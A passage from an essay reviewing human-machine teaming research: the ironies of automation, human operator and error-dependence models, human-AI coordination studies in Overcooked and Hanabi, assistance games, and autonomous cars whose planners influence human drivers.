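People also find it hard to monitor a machine for failures. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

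If the machine makes decisions, the operator also faces what Bainbridge calls an impossible task. The owners installed the machine because it decides faster and better than she does, but they ask her to confirm that its decisions are correct. She can't check its calculations as fast as it makes them. If her judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve them.

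She suggests remedies such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The best automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they fail so rarely that operators get no practice from their ordinary work.

Bainbridge cites studies in which automation sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they were free to think about it. A third found that a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to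 check the computer. These results count against the complaint that nobody can test such theories. Researchers automated one function and measured how the rest changed, which revealed effects that separate scores for the person and the machine would have missed.

De Winter and Dodou reply, correctly, that Fitts and colleagues had anticipated most of this. Fitts and colleagues warned in their 1951 report that people may not be able to monitor complex machines and take over from them, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of her skill in manual control. They also proposed the opposite arrangement, in which machines monitor people, such as equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. In the workshop, the fitter might keep bolting the legs while a sensor checked that every bolt was tight. She would stay in practice,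 but Bainbridge's question about who notices a failed alarm would also apply to the sensor.

But the warnings are not part of the list, and they conflict with its rule that each function should go to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. If the autopilot flies better than the pilot, the rule assigns the flying to the autopilot, while concern for the pilot's skill is a reason to give some of it back to the pilot. So the foresight of Fitts and colleagues is a good reason to think better of them, as de Winter and Dodou ask, but it doesn't justify the rule.

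### Two conditions for substitution

Hollnagel and Dekker argue more generally that one part can be substituted for another only if the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. They think the Fitts list is also based on the interchangeability of parts.

The fitter and the arm fail the first condition because she steadies the table top when the arm jolts it. Replacing either of them can therefore cause trouble. Suppose the workshop replaces the old arm with a new one that has the same speed and error rate but jolts the table at a different moment. The new arm meets the old specification, which did not cover the timing of the jolt. But the fitter has learned when to lean on the top, so for a few days she leans too late and some legs go in crooked.

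A far more serious case of this kind may be the Boeing 737 MAX, which Hollnagel and Dekker discuss as a failure of training. The manufacturer treated the new aircraft as interchangeable with earlier 737 models from the pilot's point of view, insisting that pilots of those models needed no training to move to it. Software was supposed to compensate for the differences between the models, but pilots and airlines did not know it existed. When it pushed the nose of the aircraft down, pilots had little chance of responding properly, and two aircraft crashed.

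Hollnagel and Dekker's wording of the first condition is too strict, though. They say that interaction almost by definition invalidates substitution. But a mechanic can replace a bolt even though it interacts with its nut, because the specification gives the diameter and thread, and the nut depends on little else. Substitution fails when the parts interact in ways that the specification leaves out. Engineers can look for the missing interaction and add it to the specification, for instance by requiring any arm that replaces the fitter to hold the table top steady.

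This condition also helps explain why a person is harder to replace than a bolt. The fitter helps in ways nobody asked for and adapts when the arm changes, so engineers can't expect to specify all her interactions. Still, the condition isn't specific to people. Two arms that lift a table top together may also be hard to replace if each has been tuned to the other's movements.

The second condition presumably matters because a specification describes a part in a particular state, and wear changes that state. The arm's gripper wears down and its calibration drifts. The fitter gets tired by the afternoon but, unlike the gripper, recovers overnight and improves over months of practice. Software can track some of these changes. For example, Lippi and Marino's allocator raises a person's expected times when she takes longer than planned.

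The allocation software would have more trouble with the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes, because its own assignments cause that loss. Suppose the fitter's cost for fastening is 20 and the arm's is 19, and that another arm does the placing. The software gives all the fastening to the arm to save 1 per leg. After several months without practice, the fitter's true cost may be 30, but the software updates its figures only from tasks she performs, so her recorded cost is still 20. The error becomes apparent only when the arm breaks down. Allocating by current cost would then have saved 1 per leg but made the breakdown worse, and the calculation does not include that effect. Engineers could account for it, for example by requiring the fitter to fasten a certain number of legs each week, but they would first have to know that her skill depends on what the software assigns.

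### What changes when machines improve

The six human strengths on the Fitts list are much less secure than they were in 1951. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that surpassed people at recognising faces and lip-reading under certain circumstances, and statistical predictions that competed with human judgement. They maintained that people in highly automated systems still keep track of the bigger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. Current AI systems built on language models can change their approach when one fails, without a designer having listed the alternatives, whereas Fitts and colleagues had thought a machine would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. People may still do most of the improvising in many workplaces, but that no longer shows that a machine couldn't do it.

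The allocation rule, "automate what machines do better," still applies however good machines become. As they improve, it assigns them more functions, but without the eleven entries it doesn't specify which ones.

The critics also lose some of their arguments as machines improve. Hollnagel and Dekker value the variability of human performance because it lets people fill the gaps between the work designers imagined and the work that has to be done. If a machine can fill the same gaps, this is no longer a reason to keep a person. Woods contrasts literal-minded machines with people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. Better machines weaken the contrast in sensitivity to context, but even a robot arm that can improvise has no pay to lose when a table leg gives way. Having a stake, however, isn't a difference in how well a person or machine performs a function.

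The arguments from interaction hold up better. A machine that improvises may be harder to replace than a rigid one. If the arm changes its method when a leg won't fit, the fitter has to work out what it is doing and adjust. A replacement arm with the same average speed might improvise differently. Bainbridge's argument could also get stronger, since a machine that fails less often gives the fitter less practice at taking over.

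In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, a post on a forum for human factors researchers, Michael Rayo complains that most AI developers treat a system's level of automation as a reliable description of its performance. He says the level describes only the most the machine can do, and that a machine that can perform a function on its own may still not perform it acceptably in joint work. He gives no data for this opinion, but it fits the studies that Bainbridge cites.

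The ironies depend on somebody staying in the system as a monitor or a reserve. If the machine needs neither, the fitter's fading skill no longer matters to production. Fitts and colleagues listed full automation, with no human operators, as one of four possible futures for air traffic control. Bainbridge thought substantial human involvement would always remain, partly because automating every mode of operation can cost more than the product is worth, and partly because the public won't accept high-risk systems without a person in them. Both reasons could apply even if people were worse than machines at everything.

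So the functional argument doesn't show that a machine can never replace the fitter. If the workshop ran without her for a year, through breakdowns and bad batches of timber, and the tables were as good as before, Bainbridge's and Woods's arguments would give no reason to oppose the change. But the engineers could only have found this out by trying, because they couldn't have predicted it from the fitter's records and the arm's.

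## Do models of people hold up when real people join the team?

The fitter's records contain little more than an average time and an error rate, but researchers have built much richer human models. These are descriptions of behaviour that a designer, planner or robot uses to predict what a person will do. A fair test of the prediction claim has to include these richer models.

Researchers in three fields have compared such models with real people. In manual control, engineers model how pilots steer. Reliability analysts estimate how often nuclear plant operators make mistakes. In machine learning, researchers train programs to play a cooperative game with artificial partners, then pair the programs with people.

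### Steering a machine

Aircraft designers need to know whether a pilot will be able to steer the aircraft. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a report for NATO, McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote the engineer Koppen, who argued before the Second World War that a satisfactory design requires knowledge of both the airplane and the pilot. The report sets out what was known about the pilot as a "dynamic control component", so this field openly treated the pilot as a component.

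In the basic experiment, an unpredictable disturbance keeps pushing a dot away from the centre of a screen, and the operator moves a stick to bring it back. Engineers record how her stick movements depend on the error, which is the dot's distance from the centre. They then describe the operator and the machine with one formula each, called a transfer function. For each frequency ω at which the input swings, the transfer function gives the size of the output's swing and how far it lags behind the input. When the output of one part feeds into the next, engineers multiply the two formulas.

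McRuer and Jex (1967), in *A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models*, reviewed the theory that grew out of this work. Its best-known result is the crossover model. With Y_p for the operator and Y_c for the machine, it reads

Y_p · Y_c ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here j is the square root of −1, τ is the operator's effective delay, and ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the product on the left has a magnitude of 1. The formula holds only near ω_c, but behavior in that range largely determines whether the dot settles or swings out of control.

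Dividing by jω corresponds to adding up over time, and multiplying by e^(−jωτ) corresponds to a delay of τ seconds. So the dot moves back towards the centre at a speed of ω_c times the error τ seconds ago. If ω_c is 3 and the dot was 2 centimetres off τ seconds earlier, it moves at 6 centimetres per second.

The formula describes only the operator and the machine together. To find out what the operator does, an engineer has to divide by the machine's transfer function, in which K stands for the sensitivity of the stick:

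| The stick sets the dot's | Machine, Y_c | Operator, Y_p | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | K/(jω) | (ω_c/K) · e^(−jωτ) | Pushes in proportion to the error |
| Acceleration | K/(jω)² | (ω_c/K) · jω · e^(−jωτ) | Pushes in proportion to how fast the error is changing |

With a velocity-controlled stick, she pushes and then eases off as the dot nears the centre. If the stick controls acceleration, as with a spacecraft's thrusters, the same habit would be disastrous. The dot would gather speed all the way to the centre and shoot past it, and because of her delay each swing would be wider than the last. She has to push the stick the other way before the dot arrives. (She must still respond a little to the size of the error, or the dot could come to rest off-centre, but that matters at lower frequencies than the formula covers.)

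Engineers call this anticipation "lead", and supplying it has drawbacks. McRuer and Krendel chart how the operator's delay varies with the amount of lead and how much worse pilots rate an aircraft that requires it.

An engineer who measured the operator on the velocity-controlled device and recorded the result as her specification would conclude that nobody could control the other device. A smaller change can lead to the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ω_c is 3, the delay τ is 0.3 seconds, and each degree of stick moves the dot at 1 centimetre per second. The operator then gives 3 degrees of stick per centimetre of error. If the engineer fits a stick that is twice as sensitive and the operator still gives 3 degrees, ω_c doubles to 6. Delayed correction of this kind is stable only while ω_c × τ stays below π/2, or about 1.57, and 6 × 0.3 is 1.8. The old specification therefore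 predicts that the dot will swing ever more widely. According to the crossover model, the operator will instead halve her response to 1.5 degrees, and the dot will behave as before.

The model has limits even for steering. Part of the operator's output, the "remnant", doesn't fit the formula, and both ω_c and τ vary somewhat with the task. If the disturbance is regular enough for her to learn, she starts to anticipate the error instead of just reacting to it, and McRuer and Krendel need further models for that. Within its range, though, the theory could predict new phenomena as well as explain old test results by 1967, according to McRuer and Jex.

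So engineers can treat a person as a control component and predict her behavior accurately if they know which machine she is controlling. The same would apply to an autopilot that adjusted itself to each aircraft. It would also lack a fixed specification, so engineers would have to describe it by the result it is meant to produce.

### Two checkers who each miss one fault in a hundred

Reliability analysts often need only the probability that a person gets something wrong. One of their most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. An analyst breaks a job into a tree of steps, gives each step a probability of human error, and combines these into a probability that the job fails, much as an engineer could do for pumps and valves.

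Suppose the fitter checks every table for loose legs and a colleague then checks it again. Each of them, working alone, misses 1 loose leg in 100. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 loose leg in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

But the colleague knows that the fitter has already checked the table, and may only glance at it. The two may also share a bad lamp or a bad checklist. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence. An analyst chooses a level by considering, for example, how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person fails if the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the second person's ordinary error probability, here 0.01.

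| Dependence | Formula | Colleague misses a leg the fitter missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With high dependence, about 50 loose legs in 10,000 get past both checkers, compared with 1 if the checks were independent. A manager who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about 50. The manager would also think the second check twice as useful as it is, because it would catch about 50 of the fitter's 100 misses, not the expected 99.

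Like the correlation term in Fitts's formula for combined errors, this correction needs a number that can't be calculated from separate records of the two checkers. Swain and Guttmann didn't have good data for it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that every formula in the table is a weighted average of N and 1. The weight on 1 is 5 per cent for low dependence, about 14 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for these weights in the handbook and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

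Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent. For each of eight pairs of actions, they counted how many students failed the first action and how many of those also failed the second. The estimated weights ran from about 20 to 100 per cent, which suggests that no single level suits every pair.

These figures are preliminary and come from very small counts. One of the 100 per cent estimates depends on a single student, who was the only one of 16 to fail the first action and also failed the second. The method also requires the second action's ordinary error probability, and Yang and Park assumed a standard value of 0.001 instead of measuring it. In the pair with the lowest estimate, five students failed the first action and one of them failed the second. If students fail that second action a fifth of the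 time anyway, the correct estimate is zero.

The THERP formulas also can't represent a person who compensates for someone else's errors. A colleague who knows the fitter has had a bad morning may check more carefully than usual, so the fitter's errors make hers less likely. Yang and Park set any negative estimate to zero.

Machine failures aren't always independent either, since two alarms on the same power supply will fail together. But the colleague's error rate depends partly on what she believes about the fitter, so the workshop might change it just by not telling her who checked the table first. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has moved some way towards modelling such effects. In its newer method, analysts examine how the failure of one action changes the context for later ones, whereas with older methods they mainly looked for shared features such as the same staff or location.

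### Partners trained on copies of themselves

In self-play, a program learns a game by repeatedly playing with copies of itself and reinforcing whatever earns points. Self-play can make a program very good, and it produced programs that beat the best human players of Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suspected that self-play would work much less well for cooperation.

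They illustrate the reason with two small games. In the competitive game, the program picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that earns 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but they get 1, the worst possible result, if the partner blunders. A program that wrongly assumes perfect play therefore scores higher than predicted when an opponent makes mistakes and lower when a partner does.

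To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup on a dish for 20 points. They used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make a soup alone.

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained a neural network on half of the recordings to imitate the players' moves, and used this network as their human model. They then trained an agent to score well alongside the model, and compared it with one agent trained by self-play and another trained with a varied population of agents. In simulations, a second network, trained on the other half of the recordings, stood in for a real person.

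The agents trained without human play scored very well with agents of their own type and far worse with the stand-in. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population-trained agent) but smaller than in the simulations.

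Carroll and colleagues suggest that the benefit of the human model was smaller with real people because real people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agent usually kept to one direction of travel and collided with people until they gave way. In the cramped kitchen, it always left the pot by the same route, and people learned to keep clear. The simulated stand-in couldn't learn, so the simulations exaggerated the benefit by treating the human as a fixed part.

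Every agent had to rely on some model of its human partner. The self-play agent had in effect learned to act as if its partner were like itself, but the researchers found that such agents predicted people's actions poorly. The imitation network predicted them better, and the agent trained with it was the better partner. This is evidence for modelling people, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. The imitation network behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may just have learned to cope with more situations. They think this is unlikely, because population training should also have made agents robust and didn't help.

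They also found that a wrong model of a person can be worse than a crude one. When they gave the imitation network to a planning program that treated its predictions as exact, the program got stuck in loops with a stand-in whose behavior differed slightly from those predictions.

### Hanabi and its private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game, scored out of 25, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Two players who know each other well can use a hint to convey more than its literal meaning. Agents in self-play do this too. Some learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner to play the newest card, and a person who doesn't know that code will misread the hint.

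Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected average scores for two-player games from earlier work:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

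The scores in the first row are stronger evidence against interchangeability than anything people did. Agents trained by the same method, with the same excellent record, could hardly play with one another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports a more extreme case, in which teams of separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero. No people were involved and the agents met the same specification, but replacing one with another ruined the team.

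Other-Play was designed to prevent such private codes, and it narrowed the gap with people considerably. For comparison, pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The scores of 15.8 and 17 are only roughly comparable because the players and decks were different. Online players also often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases averages from such sites.

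In their own experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent with handwritten rules based partly on human conventions. The participants didn't know which was which. Their scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), although with so few people a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. But the participants clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and thought they understood it better. One participant scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

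Experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner. They also note that Other-Play's training assumed a partner who had also prepared to play with strangers, but human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards.

### How far the gap has closed

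By 2025, people no longer preferred agents with handwritten rules to every learned agent. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi. Each person played four games with each of two agents, out of eight in the study. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, ahead of the rule-based ones. The simplest learns to act only on what the cards and hints literally show, without assuming that its partner follows any convention. The next version assumes that its partner plays like the simplest one.

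This method uses no recordings of people. It seems to work by removing the private codes, which makes the agent easier for a stranger to understand. SmartBot and Other-Play got comparable ratings this time, so the strong preference found in 2021 may be partly because that study had many experienced players.

Agents' test scores with other machines were a poor predictor of how people rated them. Other-Play scored best with a mixed pool of unfamiliar agents, but people gave it low ratings. Across all the agents except one that moved at random, these scores did not correlate significantly with people's ratings. Even the score that a person and an agent achieved together had a correlation of only 0.20 with the person's rating, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

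People did react strongly to obvious mistakes. Siu and colleagues gave them a button to flag questionable moves. Of the card plays they flagged, 43 per cent involved a card already known to be unplayable. The researchers calculate that when an agent discards known playable cards 1 percentage point more often, its rating is 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. That is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one did this in more than about half a per cent of its moves.

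The 2025 study compared agents only with one another, not with human partners, so it doesn't show how close the best agent comes to a person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) allows this comparison because each of its 94 participants played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Its purpose was to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, so it too focused on people's perceptions.

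In Overcooked, people have scored higher with at least one learned agent than with an expert human partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested several agents with people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Participants averaged a score of 3.25 with the expert, and only CoMeDi, an agent that had learned to cope with several deliberately different conventions, did better. The result covers one kitchen and only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

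Other reports of progress did not test agents with live people. *BCR-DRL* (2024) evaluated its agents in Overcooked with the imitation networks that Carroll and colleagues had built, and with a synthetic partner that acted more randomly. Tests with imitation networks are easy to run and repeat, but the networks don't adapt, and the original experiment had already found a smaller effect with people than with the networks. A better score with the networks shows that an agent suits the players recorded in 2019, but only a trial with live people can show whether it suits others.

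An agent's score can also depend on whether the person wants what it was trained to deliver. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person decides to make tomato soup, perhaps because she dislikes onions. The agent has trained with partners who always aimed for the highest reward, which meant making onion soup. It ignores her tomatoes and adds onions to her pot, and the mixed soup earns no reward.

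In a few narrow games, the best learned partners now score about as well as people, or people rate them above rule-based agents. There is much less evidence about long tasks in which partners get to know each other. In 2026, Mirsky and colleagues still listed understanding people as an open challenge, even for agents that use large language models. A language model can produce a plausible account of what a person intends, then fail to revise it when the person does something else. Mirsky and colleagues recommend building explicit partner models that record the evidence for each belief about a person and how certain it is, and testing these models over time and with different partners.

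### Fixed parts and adapting ones

An agent may not need a detailed human model if it can adapt quickly and make its plans clear. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) presents S#, an algorithm for repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can gain in the short run by exploiting the other. S# chooses among ready-made strategies based on how much each is likely to earn and whether it fits the partner's latest proposal. It can also send simple messages about what it plans to do.

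Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 participants and 472 games. In the last study, people cooperated with S# about as often as with other people. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether the partner was S# or a person. Pairs of S# did better than pairs of people, mainly because some people broke their promises or abandoned cooperation that was working. But an agent can learn by trial and error when a bad round loses only a few points, whereas a robot arm holding one end of a heavy table has to predict what the fitter will do.

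None of this counts against modelling people as such. The operator of the stick is highly predictable once the engineer's model includes the machine, and somebody could measure the checkers' joint error rate. In Overcooked, a rough model of people worked better than assuming they would play like the agent. Each time, the description that failed had left out the other members of the team, and this also happened in Hanabi between two machines.

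The evidence for the prediction claim still comes from tasks with a fixed goal. The crossover model describes an operator who is trying to centre the dot, but it doesn't cover one who decides that the dot should be somewhere else. The cook who wants tomato soup is a mild example of the same problem. A planner that could predict such choices might also act to influence them, and accurate prediction would not justify doing so.

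The design claim holds up less well, because the parts interact in all three fields, and accounting for those interactions takes much more data. Lamon and colleagues tested an allocator with 19 actions and two workers, which needed at most 38 costs for individual work. If each cost also depends on whether the other worker is idle or which of the other 18 actions that worker is doing, the number rises to 38 × 19 = 722, and replacing either worker could change all of them.

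Engineers can avoid measuring every combination if they find a regularity in how the pair behaves, as they did for steering. Siu and colleagues looked for a similar regularity in teamwork: a measure of an agent's behaviour that would predict how people rate it as a partner. The measures they tried correlated with the ratings at about 0.5 at most. They had expected such a measure to be unusually easy to find in Hanabi because the game restricts communication so tightly, and they doubt that a general-purpose measure exists for less restricted teams.

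## Whose goals does the system serve, and may it plan through people?

The cook who wanted tomato soup did badly because her partner had been trained for a goal that was fixed before she arrived. Most team models also fix the goal in advance. Engineers choose a measure, such as points for soup or the total cost in an allocation program, and every member's job is to optimise it. The model can represent a person who wants something else only as a member who makes mistakes.

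*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the person's goal instead. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

### A robot that has to find out the goal

In an ordinary team game, both players know the function R(s, a_H, a_R), which gives the payoff at each step from the state of the world s, the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R. In an assistance game, the payoff is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the person observes the actual one. At each step, they act, see each other's actions and collect the same reward. The robot can learn about θ only from what the person does, including anything she tells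 it.

Suppose the arm in the workshop is holding a bracket, and its software estimates a 0.6 probability that the fitter wants it on the left. The reward is 1 for placing it on the side she wants and −1 for placing it on the wrong side. If the arm places it on the left now, the expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If the arm first asks her on a screen, the bracket goes in the right place, but the interruption subtracts 0.1, so the reward is 0.9.

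| What the software contains | Place it on the left now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Her wish is unknown, 60% likely to be left | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Her wish is unknown, 97% likely to be left | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| A fixed payoff that rewards left | 1 | 0.9 |

With the fixed payoff, asking only wastes 0.1. If the fitter wants the bracket on the right, the software still records a success. A robot in an ordinary team game can gain by asking about facts, such as whether a bolt is tight, but not by asking what the team should try to achieve.

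The middle row shows a limit of the approach. Acting on a probability p is worth 2p − 1, so with these numbers asking is the better choice only when p is below 0.95. If the 97 per cent figure comes from a poor model of the fitter, the arm will put the bracket in the wrong place without consulting her. The game gives the robot a reason to ask her when it is unsure, which is weaker than giving her a right to be asked.

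The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, and if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 at first but gives the robot a more accurate impression of her preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on assistance games, rests on the same point, since it lets the person's best strategy depend on what the robot currently believes.

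Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person as a second decision-maker in their game, and contrast this with an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, which treated her as part of the robot's environment. Yet their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes that somebody can program both the person and the robot. They concede that this is clearly infeasible, but think the result might help train people to teach better. They tested the teaching idea with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the robot learned more from demonstrations meant to instruct than from expert demonstrations. A program computed both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment does not show how real people teach.

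Early assistance games were also tiny, with around ten or fewer possible goals for the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### Which person's goal?

The equations don't require θ to be the person's wish. Suppose the workshop's software knows which table the customer has ordered, and the fitter has to work it out from the parts the arm brings her. The same game describes this arrangement, with the arm and the fitter swapping roles. The designers create the difference in standing between person and robot when they decide whose wishes θ represents.

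In a workplace, the system may most naturally serve the owner's goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) sets incentives so that an employee (the agent) will serve the employer's interests. In their game, the robot takes the employee's place. So the fitter may be the arm's principal while she decides where a bracket goes, and the owner's agent for the rest of the day. To the owner, the fitter and the arm are both agents. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an employee has desires of her own and needs a reason to do what the employer wants, whereas a robot would only need to know the right reward function, because engineers could program it in.

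Putting "the human's" reward into the software protects only the person whose reward it is. If θ is the owner's wish for more tables, an arm could fulfil it perfectly and still set a faster pace than the fitter wants.

Designers could try to take everybody's goals into account. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people with different aims. In one game, people show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. This gives each person a reason to mislead the robot, for example by acting as if she cared more about an option than she does. She has less reason to do so if misleading the robot requires her to choose options she likes less. Impossibility theorems from voting theory can also apply to such games, as the paper points out, so better software alone may not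 solve the problem. Adding up payoffs is also a decision about standing, since it lets a large benefit to the owner outweigh a moderate harm to the fitter.

### Steering other drivers

A robot can treat a person very differently while using a similar model of her. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, object that autonomous cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and then keep out of the way, which makes the cars defensive and hard to read. Their own planner takes into account that drivers react to the car. The researchers' poster for the same work gives the calculation:

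u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the current situation, u_R is a plan for the car's steering and acceleration, and R_R is the car's reward. u_H*(x, u_R) is the driver's predicted response to that plan. The planner calculates this response by assuming that she roughly maximises her own reward function, which the researchers estimate from recorded driving. It then picks the plan with the highest reward for the car, given her predicted response.

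Suppose the car is about to change lanes near another driver. Merging behind her scores 5. Merging ahead of her scores 8 if she brakes and causes a crash if she doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) A planner that treats her as an object moving at constant speed predicts a crash if it merges ahead, so it merges behind. The new planner predicts that she will brake, because she would rather lose a second than crash, and it merges ahead.

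Sadigh and colleagues' planner produced several such manoeuvres without anyone programming them individually. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. A user study in which people drove the other car suggested that the planner could change their driving as intended.

In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) explains why the model treats the driver of the other vehicle as a follower. In a full two-player game, the driver would also try to influence the car. But such games are very hard to solve, and people tend not to play them as game theory predicts. So Sadigh assumes that the car commits to a plan and the driver makes her best response to it. Engineers call the result an underactuated system, one in which some parts have no motor and move only because other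 parts do. Here, the car controls its own wheels directly and the other vehicle through its driver.

This is an unusually literal form of the component view, but Sadigh defends it as a way of taking people more seriously. Her overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, complains that the industry treats people like moving obstacles when they are intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies. The complaint is fair, since the older planner leaves out the driver's ability to respond and the newer one includes it. But the newer planner includes the driver's response because it is useful to the car, and it uses the driver's reward function only to predict what the driver will do.

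A planner could use the same prediction to benefit the driver too. Suppose braking lowers her reward by 2 on a dry road and by 4 on a wet one. A planner that maximised the sum of her reward and the car's would merge ahead on the dry road, where 8 − 2 = 6 is more than 5, and behind on the wet one, where 8 − 4 = 4 is less than 5. Sadigh's planner would merge ahead both times unless its designers had made the car's reward account for the driver's loss. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) mentions one way to do this, a penalty for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly.

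Some planners influence drivers to benefit traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes cars that act to prompt particular reactions from human drivers so that the road can carry more vehicles. Sadigh's overview also describes a pricing scheme for autonomous ride services that aims to reduce congestion by offering passengers routes at different prices. A passenger who sees the prices can still choose the fast route, but a driver with two lanes blocked has fewer options.

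A car can also learn about a driver by provoking her. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had the car make small moves to reveal a driver's style or level of attention, and found that this worked significantly better than passive observation. In a simulation from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a passive car infers that a driver stuck behind it wants to go no faster than it does. The active car tests how fast she wants to go. If she seems to be in a hurry, it moves beside a gap in the next lane and brakes to block her, and she changes lanes. The test serves the same purpose as the arm's question about the bracket, but the driver doesn't know she is being tested.

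### Repeated encounters, trust and changing wishes

Drivers learn from these encounters, and if a car always gives way, they stop letting it in. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports robots that maintained their influence on people over more than 25 interactions, more effectively than earlier methods did. Methods for maintaining influence often rely on making the robot unpredictable so that the person stays cautious.

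Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tried to limit the damage this does to trust. Their planner estimates how likely the driver thinks the car is to yield. It then minimises

β × (influence cost) + (1 − β) × (trust cost)

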